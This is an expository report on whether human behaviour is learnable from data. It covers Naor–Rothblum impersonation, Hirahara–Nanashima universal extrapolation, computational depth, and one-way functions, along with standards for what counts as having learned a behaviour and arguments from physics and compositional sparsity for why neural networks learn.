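Naor and Rothblum measure Eve's uncertainty about the secret by its Shannon entropy, which is s bits if all 2^s possible secrets are equally likely. They prove that in the second case the next message reduces this entropy by at least ε²δ/32 bits on average. Since the entropy cannot fall below zero, the second case can't keep occurring forever.

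The factor ε² arises because small differences between forecasts reveal very little information. Suppose Bob sends a secret bit correctly with probability 0.6 and flips it otherwise. Alice assigns probability 0.6 to the correct bit, while Eve assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, so their forecasts differ by 0.1. Each message then reveals only about 0.03 bits of information about the secret, so it takes about 35 messages to use up one bit of entropy.

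An Eve who runs in polynomial time can't go through all the possible secrets. But if there are no one-way functions, she can treat the public record as the output of a function whose input is all the random bits that G and D used. Sampling a random inverse then gives her an initial secret with the right probability. She can draw several secrets this way and compare their forecasts, which takes a second use of inversion, to find out whether the next message is predictable. Naor and Rothblum conclude that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If they exist, Bob can use the secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and send a new piece of its output in each round.

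Their proof also implies that, without one-way functions, an efficient judge can tell two efficiently sampled distributions apart almost as well as a judge with unlimited computing power. The efficient judge considers a sampler that picks one of the two distributions at random and then draws an item from it. Given an item, the judge finds random seeds that would have produced it and counts how many of them make the sampler pick each distribution.

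### Learning from an unknown program

Eve has to know the programs G and D, and nobody has such a program for a human brain. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested a way around this, based on Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on prediction. A learner that doesn't know which program produced its data can consider all programs and give more weight to shorter ones. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, turned this suggestion into a precise algorithm and proved that it works.

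The idea starts from a universal computer U, which can run any program. U receives t random bits as input and runs for t steps. The *time-bounded universal distribution* Q^t gives the probability of each possible output. Short programs have a large influence on Q^t because random bits are more likely to begin with a given short program than with a given long one.

To see how this leads to predictions, suppose that only two programs matter. One is 3 bits long and prints coin flips. The other is 5 bits long and prints 010101 and so on. Random input begins with the first program one time in 8 and with the second one time in 32. Now suppose that the output so far is 0101. The coin-flip program produces this one time in 16, so the probability of getting both that program and this output is 1/8 × 1/16, or 1/128. The alternating program always produces it, so the probability for that program is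 1/32, four times as large. The probability that the alternating program produced the output is therefore 0.8, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.9. After eight bits of the same pattern, the probability of another 0 is over 99 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to any efficient sampler D. If a program of d bits describes it, a random input begins with that program with probability about 2^(−d), and U then behaves exactly like D. So, once t is large enough to run the sampler, every output x satisfies

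Q^t(x) ≥ D(x)/2^(O(d)),

where O(d) stands for at most a fixed multiple of d. Computer scientists say that Q^t *dominates* D. It may give far too little probability to what D produces, but only by a factor that depends on the length of the sampler's description and not on the amount of data.

This factor limits how badly Q^t can predict. The KL divergence of D from Q^t is the average number of extra bits needed to encode D's output with Q^t as the model, and domination implies that it is at most O(d). In the toy example, encoding the alternating sequence takes at most five extra bits, however long it is. If the data consist of m observations, the total KL divergence is at least the sum of the expected KL divergences for predicting each observation from the ones before it, so the average per observation is at most O(d)/m. With enough data, most predictions must therefore be good.

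The number of observations needed follows in two steps. If the average divergence is small compared with ε²δ, then it exceeds ε² in at most a fraction δ of the rounds. And whenever the divergence is at most ε², a standard inequality guarantees that the statistical distance is at most ε. For a sampler with an initial state of s bits, Hirahara and Nanashima state the resulting number of observations as

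m = O(s/(ε²δ)).

(The full theorem has s + n in place of s, where n is the length of one observation in bits.) For ε = δ = 0.1, 1/(0.1² × 0.1) = 1,000, so the learner needs 1,000 observations per bit of initial state, up to a constant factor, to come within a distance of 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten.

The constant is moderate in simple cases. If the learner knows the program and the initial state consists of s random bits, the same argument gives a bound of about 350 observations per bit. For a 128-bit key, that is about 45,000 observations, far more than the 150 answers that were enough to identify one. The bound is larger because it has to cover sources that are noisy, change over time and give only a little information about their initial state with each observation.

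None of this makes prediction fast. A learner that tried every input to U would have to go through 2^t of them. Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithm instead uses inversion, in three steps:

1. Take the function that runs U on a t-bit input and returns only the beginning of the output, cut to the length of the data seen so far.
2. Find a random input for which this function returns exactly those data.
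3. Run U on that input and read off what comes next.

This is *universal extrapolation*. Only the second step requires that there be no one-way functions.

The learner picks a random round among the first m and makes its prediction then. Naor and Rothblum had thought that a learner must use its knowledge of the programs to decide when to predict, because Bob might send fixed messages for a thousand rounds and only then begin to use his secret. A learner that always predicted after the thousandth round would fail against him. But if it picks the round at random, Bob can't make it fail often, because it can predict badly in only a small fraction of the rounds.

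An algorithm that extrapolates imitates the source, and it needs an extra step to predict well. If a source prints 1 two times in three and 0 otherwise, a perfect imitation matches the next bit only 5/9 of the time, while always guessing 1 is right 2/3 of the time. To predict better, the learner can extrapolate many times from the same data and choose the most common result. It can also use these extrapolations to list the most likely results with their probabilities.

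With a refined version of this method, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner comes within ε of the best possible predictor's accuracy, even on noisy data, using O(s/ε²) examples. The method also removes the second restriction in the work of Blum and colleagues by allowing the process that sets the responses to influence which situations occur.

Several learning tasks thus turn out to be equivalent on average, although they seem to differ greatly in difficulty. One is to do slightly better than chance on efficiently computable functions with random inputs, when the learner can also ask for the function's value on inputs of its choice. Another is to come close to the best possible accuracy from observation alone, on data from an unknown efficient source. If efficient learners can always do the first, they can always do the second. (Strictly speaking, these theorems concern functions that are hard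 to invert for infinitely many input lengths, rather than for all sufficiently large ones.)

### Computational depth and the formation of a brain

A guarantee that holds on average leaves open which hidden states defeat the learner. Hirahara and Nanashima answer this with a quantity called *computational depth*. For a string x and a time limit t, it is

cd^t(x) = q^t(x) − K(x).

Here K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x, however long it takes. q^t(x) is −log₂ Q^t(x), roughly the number of bits needed to describe x to a computer that can run for only t steps. A string is deep if it has a short description, but every short description takes a very long time to unpack.

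A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are almost certainly shallow too, because they have no short description. The answers to a million very hard yes-or-no puzzles could be deep, because a short program might find them all by exhaustive search, while a fast program might have to contain the answers.

Hirahara and Nanashima's learner runs in time exponential in the depth of the initial state. The number of observations it needs does not depend on the depth. What makes this useful is a lemma showing that efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. For any efficient sampler and any t that is large enough compared with its running time, the probability of an output with depth above k is at most

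2^(−k + log₂ t + O(1)).

For example, if t is a trillion (about 2^40), the probability of a depth above 60 is about one in a million, up to a constant factor.

A counting argument shows why. Suppose a fast sampler has 2^100 equally likely outputs. Each has a fast description of about 100 bits, because running the sampler on the right random bits produces it. An output with a depth above 60 would need a slow description of fewer than 40 bits. There are fewer than 2^40 such descriptions, so the sampler produces such a deep output with probability below 2^40/2^100 = 2^(−60).

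Suppose that the formation of a brain is itself an efficient process, in which genes, development, experience and many chance events produce the state the brain is in when observation begins. That state is then almost certainly shallow. If one-way functions do not exist, the learner would therefore succeed with nearly everyone, except people whose brains had reached a deep state by an extraordinary accident.

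The guarantee weakens as the process gets longer. The lemma allows a depth of about log₂ t, and the learner's running time is exponential in the depth, so the running time can grow as a power of t. It can therefore be much longer if the process has to include the evolution of the species as well as one person's development.

The brain's data would be learnable even though nobody knows the brain's program. Hirahara and Nanashima make a similar point about Bloom filters, which are compact records of a set, such as a list of trusted email senders, that sometimes wrongly accept an outsider. If one-way functions don't exist, a single attacking program can find such an error in any filter that uses little memory, without seeing the filter's code. The attack takes time polynomial in the time taken to generate that code, so the filter's designer would have to use vastly more computing time than the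 attacker to prevent it.

If one-way functions do exist, shallowness does not guarantee learnability. A random 128-bit key is almost certainly shallow, yet it can make a device's output unpredictable. So the fact that brains form efficiently does not make the intuitive argument valid.

### The size of the hidden state

Fortnow objects that Hirahara and Nanashima's result covers only distributions with a relatively small initial state, whereas he wants a theory of machine learning that can deal with complex ones. The theorem allows the initial state to be as long as any fixed power of n, which is a loose limit on its growth, but the objection is reasonable when we put in actual numbers.

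An eighty-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. At one observation per second, with a constant of 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, a complete record of that life would be enough for an initial state of about 2.5 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. An initial state of a billion bits would require a trillion observations, which would take more than 30,000 years at the same rate.

These figures are upper bounds for the worst case, and a particular source may need far fewer observations. But Naor and Rothblum prove that for some sources the number must grow at least in proportion to the length of the initial secret, so no general method can avoid the problem. They also show that the relevant quantity in their setting is the entropy of the initial state, not its length. Anything a learner already knows about brains in general doesn't add to the number of observations it needs, and records of many people could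 help it learn what they have in common. It would still have to learn the information that distinguishes one person from another and affects what they do, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of that there is.

The theorem also gives no practical limit on computing time. A polynomial running time could still grow as a high power of the size of the data, so even if someone proved that one-way functions don't exist, the resulting learner might be too slow to use.

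### Whether one-way functions exist

Nobody has proved or disproved that one-way functions exist. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that they exist, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on nearly every instance that anyone can generate. Proving that some problems in NP are hard on average would not be enough either, because a one-way function also lets someone generate a hard problem together with its solution, by choosing x first and then computing f(x). Impagliazzo and Levin, following earlier work, distinguish generating problems that are hard for others from generating problems that are hard for oneself.

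In 1995 Impagliazzo used the name Pessiland for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. He considered it the worst of five possible worlds because it would have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" instead, because learning would be easy there. Researchers have not ruled out that we live in it.

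Most computer scientists nevertheless expect that one-way functions exist. There are many candidates of different kinds, including multiplication, noisy linear equations and random logical formulas. Decades of work have not produced an efficient general method for inverting them, but the fact that people and machines haven't found one is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

The answer may also be a matter of degree. According to Impagliazzo and Levin, the average time needed for universal extrapolation is polynomially related to that needed to invert the hardest one-way function. If every efficiently computable function could be inverted in slightly more than polynomial time, universal extrapolation would also take only slightly more than polynomial time. They conclude that any given level of technology allows either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both.

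Particular schemes sometimes fail. The security of SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, relied on the difficulty of finding certain maps between elliptic curves, and the US standards agency was considering it as a defence against quantum computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which described an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

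An attack on one scheme shows at most that one candidate one-way function is easier to invert than people had thought. It is little evidence about candidates that rest on unrelated problems, and a single one-way function is enough to produce data that no efficient learner can predict. Showing that all efficiently produced data are learnable on average would therefore require a method that inverts every efficiently computable function on nearly all random inputs.

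## What counts as having learned a behaviour

If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict the answers of a device that runs a pseudorandom function. Yet anyone can produce answers that look like the device's by flipping coins, and nobody without the key can tell the difference. Whether this counts as having learned the device's behaviour depends on the standard of success. Three standards are common:

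- *Small statistical distance.* The learner's data must be so close in distribution to the source's that even a judge with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.
- *Correct prediction.* Given a new situation that it did not choose, the learner must give the source's response or, if the response is partly random, the right probabilities.
- *Fooling an efficient judge.* No efficient judge may have more than a negligible advantage in telling the learner's data from the source's. This is computational indistinguishability.

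The table shows which standards an efficient learner can meet for four efficient sources, assuming the cryptography is secure. The *hash function* here is a one-way function that turns a text into a short scrambled string. A *digital signature* is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it.

| What the source prints | Small statistical distance | Correct prediction | Fooling an efficient judge |
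|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | yes | yes | yes |
| Hashes, each followed by the random text it came from | yes | no | yes |
| Random inputs, each followed by a keyed function's answer | no | no | yes, if the judge lacks the key |
| Random messages, each followed by its signature | no | no | no |

### Hashes and prime factors

The hash example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post about language models that learn by predicting the next word of internet text. Yudkowsky supposes that the internet contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A model would have to factor each number to predict what follows it, but could write a realistic list by picking pairs of primes and multiplying them. Similarly, an imitator can pick a text, compute its hash and print the hash before the text. As with the RSA data of Kearns and Valiant,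 the imitator can reproduce the source's behaviour perfectly without being able to predict its output.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples involves no cryptography. A person can make up nonsense words without effort, but an observer would need to know a great deal about that person's mind to predict one of those words with a probability of 20 per cent.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs' training task is harder than being a human. A commenter called the comparison a type error, because a task has no particular difficulty until someone says how well it has to be done. Human brains also predict what their eyes will see next, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the argument that models trained on human text can't acquire abilities that humans lack. The commenter's point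 also applies to the claim that human behaviour is learnable, which has no definite meaning without a required level of accuracy.

The difficulty also depends on which part of the data comes first. If the text came before its hash, a learner that knew the hash function could predict the hash perfectly. The order can also make imitation hard for a model that writes from left to right. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that plans the whole sentence can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that has already written the number has to factor it, and will fail once the numbers are large enough.

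### The best efficient model of a pseudorandom generator

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into 1,000,000 bits. Call the distribution of its outputs D, and the distribution of 1,000,000 fair coin flips U. Someone who knew the generator could describe any output in 128 bits by giving its seed, whereas a code designed for coin flips takes 1,000,000 bits. So if no two seeds give the same output, the KL divergence of D from U is 999,872 bits. The statistical distance between them is almost 1, the largest possible value, yet no efficient test can tell D from U.

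Fortnow proves that the best efficient model of D is close to U. Fortnow defines an efficient model as a distribution μ whose probabilities a polynomial-size circuit can compute. The circuit may contain stored information, such as a neural network's trained weights. The theorem also requires that μ give every string of length n a probability of at least 2^(−n^k) for some constant k. Neural networks typically satisfy this because their last step gives every possible output some probability.

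Suppose that μ models the generator's outputs at least as well as U does, so that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U). This is certainly true of the best efficient model, because U is itself an efficient model. The proof is easiest to follow in terms of the code length L(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)), the number of bits it takes to encode the string x using μ:

1. With U as the model, every string takes exactly n bits. Since μ does at least as well on the generator's outputs, the average of L(x) over those outputs is at most n.
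2. L(x) is easy to compute and never exceeds n^k, so it gives an efficient test, which accepts x with probability L(x)/n^k. If the average of L(x) were noticeably different for truly random strings, the test would accept them at a different rate and so break the generator.
3. The average of L(x) over truly random strings is therefore at most n plus a negligible amount.
4. That average is also equal to n + KL(U‖μ), by the definition of KL divergence. So KL(U‖μ) is negligible, which means that μ is almost uniform.

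Suppose an efficient model could encode the generator's outputs in 999,999 bits on average, saving one bit. By step 2, it would also save about one bit on truly random strings, which is impossible because no code can shorten random strings on average. So no efficient model can save even one bit, although a saving of 999,872 bits is possible in principle.

The minimum probability requirement hardly matters. Without it, μ could assign extremely low probabilities to a few strings, which would make KL(U‖μ) very large. Fortnow prevents this by mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into μ, and the statistical distance between U and μ remains negligible.

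In this example, the best efficient model is easy to find because it just flips coins. Fortnow notes that this isn't true in general. For example, a source might use a cipher with a fixed 128-bit key to scramble random 128-bit blocks, printing each scrambled block followed by the original. A model that contains the key can encode each pair in 128 bits, while a coin-flipping model needs 256. So a perfect efficient model exists, but an efficient learner that found it would have broken the cipher.

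The generator uses a fresh seed for every output, so a model has nothing useful to store, but the cipher uses the same key throughout. A person is like the cipher in this respect, because the same brain produces all of their responses.

### When coin flips no longer pass

Coin flips can replace a keyed device's answers only if the judge lacks the key. In the work of Naor and Rothblum, Alice is a judge with the key, since she shares a secret with Bob. An old friend is in a similar position, sharing some of the memories that make up a person's hidden state. If the friend asks ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about those memories, an impostor who guesses will pass about one time in 1,024.

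Coin flips also fail if the judge repeats a question, since the device always gives the same answer to the same input. An imitator can solve this by choosing its own key and running the same pseudorandom function. No efficient judge who questions only the imitator will then notice anything wrong. But a judge who has already questioned the original device can ask the imitator the same questions. If the imitator hasn't seen the original's answers, it will get about half of the one-bit answers wrong. It can therefore pass as some device of this kind but not as a particular one. Similarly, it is easier to pass as a human being than to pass as a particular person to people who know them.

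An imitator of digital signatures fails even against a judge who knows no secret. The signer keeps a signing key and publishes a second key for checking signatures. A source could draw a random 128-bit message, sign it and print both. If each message has only one valid signature, a learner that knows the public key can compute the exact probability of any pair, which is 2^(−128) if the signature is valid and zero otherwise. But to print a new valid pair, the learner would have to forge a signature. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) describes this kind of source, for which an efficient learner can find an evaluator but not a generator. The opposite can also happen, as the report's earlier example of "or" gates showed.

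A learner cannot succeed by reprinting its training examples, because the real source almost never repeats a message. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) rules this out by fixing the training examples before comparing the learner's output with the source. In the paper's model, an unknown rule divides strings into valid and invalid ones. The learner sees random valid strings and must produce new ones with nearly the right distribution.

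Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, if suitable signature schemes exist, imitation can be infeasible even when several related tasks are easy. For the class of rules they construct, efficient algorithms can find a rule that fits a set of labelled examples, learn a rule from estimated averages, and sample valid strings when given the rule. They also construct a class for which imitation is easy but prediction is hard if an opponent chooses the examples one at a time and the learner must make few mistakes, so neither ability guarantees the other.

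*A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) uses a signature scheme to extend this kind of hardness to Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets as large collections of interacting two-state units. A source can therefore be hard to learn in this way even if it doesn't look like cryptographic software.

People also produce things that are easier to check than to make, such as mathematical proofs and solved puzzles, but this alone does not make them hard to imitate. If a person finds a proof efficiently by a general method, a learner could in principle acquire the same method. A digital signature is different because producing it requires a secret that an efficient learner cannot extract from the examples. Human work would be hard to imitate if producing it depended on information that is similarly hard to extract from examples of it.

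### Simulators for a limited class of judges

Theorists have obtained positive results by fixing in advance which tests a judge may use. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that any source of yes-or-no responses has a simple simulator that no test in the chosen class can distinguish from the source with an advantage above ε. The simulator combines on the order of 1/ε² tests from that class, so its size depends on ε and the size of the tests, but not on the complexity of the source.

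Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, used a similar construction to say what it means for a predicted probability to be right when an event happens only once, such as a given patient's survival for five years. A predictor gives each case i a probability p(i). The judge sees a case together with an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random with probability p(i), and must not be able to tell which. The predictor can be built as follows:

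1. Start with p(i) = 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a test whose acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes differ by more than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Wherever the outcome affects the test's answer, move p(i) by half of that difference in the direction that reduces it. Then return to step 2.

Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that people carry umbrellas on 90 per cent of rainy days. Let p be the simulated probability that a person carries an umbrella on a rainy day, starting at 0.5. A test that accepts when it is raining and the person has an umbrella accepts 45 per cent of real data but only 25 per cent of simulated data. Raising p by half of this 0.2 difference gives 0.6. The difference is then 0.15, so the next step raises p to 0.675, and further steps bring it closer to 0.9.

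Each adjustment reduces the mean squared error of the probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. The error starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) adjustments, or 33 for ε = 0.1. Each adjustment adds about three times the size of a test to the predictor, so in that case the finished predictor is at most about a hundred times as large as a test.

Whether a learner can find this predictor efficiently depends on step 2. If the class is a list of a thousand fast tests, the learner can try them all. If the class contains every circuit of a given size, there are exponentially many to try. Goldreich's note on *Generative Models of Huge Objects* explains that the search then relies on an *agnostic learning* algorithm, which looks for the rule in a class that best fits the data even if none fits perfectly. Agnostic learning is intractable for rich classes of rules under cryptographic assumptions.

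The keyed device shows why such a search must sometimes be infeasible. One of the small test circuits has the device's key built in and accepts only correct answers. A simulator that passes every small test must therefore compute the keyed function on almost every input. By the theorem, such a small simulator exists, but no efficient learner can find it.

The predictor may also have to be much larger if the judge can query it. If each test can make q queries, Dwork and colleagues' bound on the predictor's size becomes s × q^(O(1/ε²)), where s is the size of a test, because each new version may have to contain several copies of the previous one. Even with one query per test, the size can roughly triple at each adjustment, and 33 adjustments would multiply it by more than 10^15. If the judge can read the predictor's code, the bound is doubly exponential in a quantity of order 1/ε².

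Some of this growth appears unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues show that no fixed polynomial in the running time of the tests and 1/ε can bound the predictor's running time in every case, under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count groups of mutually connected points in a network. A simple judge can use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. By repeating this with increasingly hard questions, the judge can require computations that it could not carry out alone.

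Cao and Vempala obtain a simulator from the ordinary training objective of language models, without searching for tests. They consider recurrent neural networks, which process text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keep a running memory. The judge, another recurrent network, receives the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, and classifies those k tokens as coming from the original document or from the model.

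If a judge has an advantage of α, one can use it to build a slightly larger model whose prediction loss per token is lower by at least α²/(4k). The new model gives less probability to continuations that the judge flags. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by ε²/(4k), no judge of the chosen size has an advantage above ε. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the required reduction is 0.00025. Since the loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, it can drop by that much only a limited number of times as the network grows. If one picks a starting size at random from a large enough range and trains networks of two neighbouring sizes, then with probability at least 0.9 no judge of the chosen size has an advantage above ε against the resulting model.

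The required size is polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the judge, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, it is about a million times the size of the judge, up to a constant factor. But the theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which may be intractable. Cao and Vempala also leave open how many examples this would take. The model may also be extremely slow, because each improvement can require it to go through every possible continuation of k tokens. With a constant of 1 in the exponent, the bound on its running time for the same k and ε has about 4,000 digits.

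Cao and Vempala think such running times are inevitable for some sources. For example, a small judge can check a list of prime factors by multiplying them and testing that each is prime, but a model must factor the number to produce the list. A small network could factor the number by trial and error if it ran for long enough, so the theorem doesn't conflict with cryptography.

### Noise and hidden structure

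Some unpredictable behaviour is truly random, and a learner only has to match its frequencies. If random events in the brain lead someone to choose tea on 60 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, independently of everything else, a learner that gives tea a probability of 0.6 has learned all there is to learn. It satisfies all three standards, although its best guess is wrong on 40 per cent of mornings. Suppose instead that the person chooses by applying a pseudorandom function to the date, with a memorised key, and still has tea on 60 per cent of mornings. An efficient judge without the key still could not tell the same learner's choices from the person's, but the learner would be missing the rule that determines every choice.

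Dwork and colleagues give a similar example in which every outcome is fixed in advance, half of them positive and half negative, but no efficient observer can tell the positive cases from the negative ones. The best an efficient observer can do is assign every case a probability of 1/2. This model of nature is wrong, because every outcome was already fixed, but no efficient test of the outcomes can show that it is wrong.

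Prediction loss alone can't show whether a model has learned a behaviour either, because it is the sum of the source's entropy, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence of the source from the model. For a million real coin flips, a model of fair coins has a loss of 1,000,000 bits, all of it entropy. For the pseudorandom generator, the same model also has a loss of 1,000,000 bits, but only 128 of them are entropy and the other 999,872 are divergence.

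Repeating a situation can help separate noise from hidden structure, because a fixed rule gives the same answer each time. Suppose people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, forget their answers, and change 20 per cent of them when asked again. Suppose also that the noise on the two occasions is independent. If every question is equally noisy, a predictor that knew all the probabilities would be right about 89 per cent of the time. If some answers are coin flips and the rest are fixed, it would be right 80 per cent of the time. The best possible accuracy lies between these figures, so a learner that reached only 60 per cent would be missing structure. More examples or a better learning method might still find it, and the repetition alone wouldn't show whether it was cryptographically hard. Outside the laboratory, the same situation rarely occurs twice, and people remember what they said.

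### The standard that suits claims about people

Correct prediction is the best standard for the claim that human behaviour is learnable, provided that matching the frequencies counts as success where the behaviour is noise. The claim is about what people would do in situations the learner does not choose, so the learner must do more than give answers that some person might have given, or make up realistic pairs of situations and responses.

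Predictive accuracy also weights failures by how often they occur. If one response in 10,000 depends on a memorised secret, a learner that gets all of those wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

It is much easier to show that a behaviour is learnable if the learner only has to fool an efficient judge. Pseudorandom functions are then no longer counterexamples, as long as the judge has neither the key nor the original device's answers. Fixing a small class of tests in advance makes success easier still. But the claim also becomes much weaker, because coin flips would count as having learned a keyed pseudorandom function, and a system could pass as human without being able to predict what anyone will do.

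Requiring a small statistical distance over a long record favours a sceptic. In the example of the memorised secret, a record of 100,000 responses would contain about ten that depend on the secret. A judge with unlimited computing power could use those ten to detect the imitator, even if the imitator was right about everything else. Under this requirement, almost anyone who keeps a secret would count as unlearnable, but that would reveal little about whether the rest of their behaviour can be learned.

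By contrast, van Rooij and colleagues required the learner only to do slightly better than blind guessing. A proof that even this is infeasible would help the sceptic more, but a learner can meet such a low standard by picking up regularities as obvious as the rules of chess.

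## Whether physical law makes data learnable

Brains obey the laws of physics, which are simple and regular. So although efficient processes can produce unlearnable data, the ones that occur in nature might have further structure that makes their data learnable. Researchers trying to explain why neural networks work so well have looked for such structure in physical law and in efficient computation itself.

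### Why small networks can represent physical data

There are 2^(2^n) ways to sort strings of n bits into two classes, so it takes 2^n bits to specify an arbitrary one. For n above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can sort megapixel photographs into cats and dogs. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that physics partly explains this.

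They describe a probability distribution p(x) by its *Hamiltonian*, H(x) = −ln p(x), which in statistical physics corresponds to the energy of the state x. One can write H as a polynomial in the variables that make up x. An arbitrary polynomial may have an enormous number of coefficients, but physical ones tend to have few. Lin and colleagues give the example of a microphone that measures air pressure at n successive moments. For n = 1,000, three common properties of physical systems reduce the number of coefficients as follows:

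- *Low order.* Hamiltonians in physics usually have a degree between 2 and 4, so no term multiplies more than four variables together. If the degree is 2, there are 501,501 coefficients.
- *Locality.* Things directly affect only what is next to them. Keeping only the terms that link neighbouring moments leaves about 2,000 coefficients.
- *Symmetry.* If the same law holds at every moment, the coefficients repeat, and only three independent ones remain.

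A small network can compute such a polynomial, because four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes.

Lin and colleagues also point out that nature produces complicated things through a sequence of simpler steps. A deep network can devote some of its layers to each step, whereas a shallow network may need many more neurons. Multiplying 32 numbers takes about 160 neurons in a deep network, but more than four billion in a network with a single hidden layer.

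This explains why a suitable network of modest size exists. Lin and colleagues distinguish that question from learnability, or how quickly a network can find good parameters, and say their paper is "focused on expressibility and efficiency". *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) responds that the real question is how networks find the functions that work.

### Functions made of small parts

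Tomaso Poggio and his co-workers start from efficient computation instead of physics. In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (2024), Poggio and Fraser call a function of d variables *compositionally sparse* if it is a composition of a polynomial number of simpler functions, each of which depends on at most a fixed number of variables.

Suppose a function of 100 variables combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, using 99 two-variable functions in all. If these functions are moderately smooth and the permitted error is 0.1, then, up to constant factors, a deep network with the same layout needs about 9,900 parameters (99 × 10²), while a shallow network that has to handle arbitrary functions of 100 variables needs about 10^100.

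Poggio and Fraser state that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, with a mild smoothness condition for functions of real numbers. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, sketches a proof:

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes only a small part of its memory at each step, and the change depends only on a few symbols.
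2. One can therefore lay out the whole computation as a circuit of gates with at most three inputs each. If the machine runs in polynomial time, the number of gates is polynomial too.
3. A few artificial neurons can do the work of each gate. For example, a neuron that adds two bits and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2 computes "and".
4. Replacing every gate in this way gives a neural network of polynomial size that computes the function.

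The theorem applies to all efficiently computable functions, including pseudorandom functions, so it can't explain why some are learnable and others aren't.

### The cipher chip

A chip can apply a pseudorandom function with a fixed secret key to random inputs and print each input with the first bit of the result. Its particles obey the same low-order, local and symmetric laws as everything else, and it computes each result step by step, using gates with two or three inputs. It therefore satisfies the premises of both arguments. If the chip has 100,000 gates and ten neurons can replace each gate, a network of a million neurons can reproduce the bits exactly. But no efficient learner can use the printed data to find such a network, or any other predictor that does noticeably better than chance, because that would break the pseudorandom function.

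Both arguments therefore show what a network can represent, but not what a learner can find from data. Their proponents have mostly acknowledged this. Poggio and Fraser write that whether training can find a network matching a function's sparse structure is "an open question", but they also say that the existence of compact networks enables training in polynomial time. Poggio's 2025 paper ends with the claim that sparsity leads to efficient optimisation as well. If that meant training on inputs and outputs alone, for every efficiently computable function, it would imply that one-way functions don't exist. The paper's theorem about learning is much more limited, because it assumes training data that record what every gate does, which nobody who sees only the chip's answers has.

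*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-authored, is clearer. It states that compositional sparsity "does not guarantee" that a learner can efficiently find a compact representation from input-output pairs, citing the work of Goldreich and colleagues on pseudorandom functions as the reason.

They also describe narrower classes that are learnable, including *staircase functions* such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each variable is 1 or −1. A network can detect the effect of x₁ first, then use it to find the second term, and then the third. The product of twenty variables gives a network no such starting point, because knowing any nineteen of them doesn't help predict the result. Both functions are compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity alone doesn't explain why staircase functions are easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues leave open which sparse structures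 learners can discover.

### Variables that the learner does not see

A defender of the argument from physics could correctly reply that it applies only to data with a low-order Hamiltonian, which the chip's inputs and outputs lack. But the simple laws of physics describe the full set of variables, including the voltage on every wire inside the chip. Lin and colleagues note that discarding some variables generally makes the distribution of the rest quite complicated.

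Suppose a machine takes 100 random numbers x₁, …, x₁₀₀, each 1 or −1, and keeps a running product, s₁ = x₁, s₂ = s₁x₂, s₃ = s₂x₃ and so on. If all the running products are visible, every rule links at most three neighbouring variables. Hiding all but the last leaves only the rule that s₁₀₀ equals the product of all 100 numbers. That rule involves 101 variables, and no smaller set of them shows any pattern. Simple algebra would still reveal this rule. But if the machine used a secret selection of the numbers and sometimes made mistakes, it would be equivalent to the noisy parity machine described earlier, and nobody knows an efficient way to learn its rule.

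Standard neural networks can fail to learn such patterns in physical data. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) reports that recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers failed to learn global properties of data from noisy error-correcting codes, which store information in the joint pattern of many parts. These properties could not be detected in any small region. The paper's theory covers learners that use only estimated averages over the data, so a different kind of learner might succeed.

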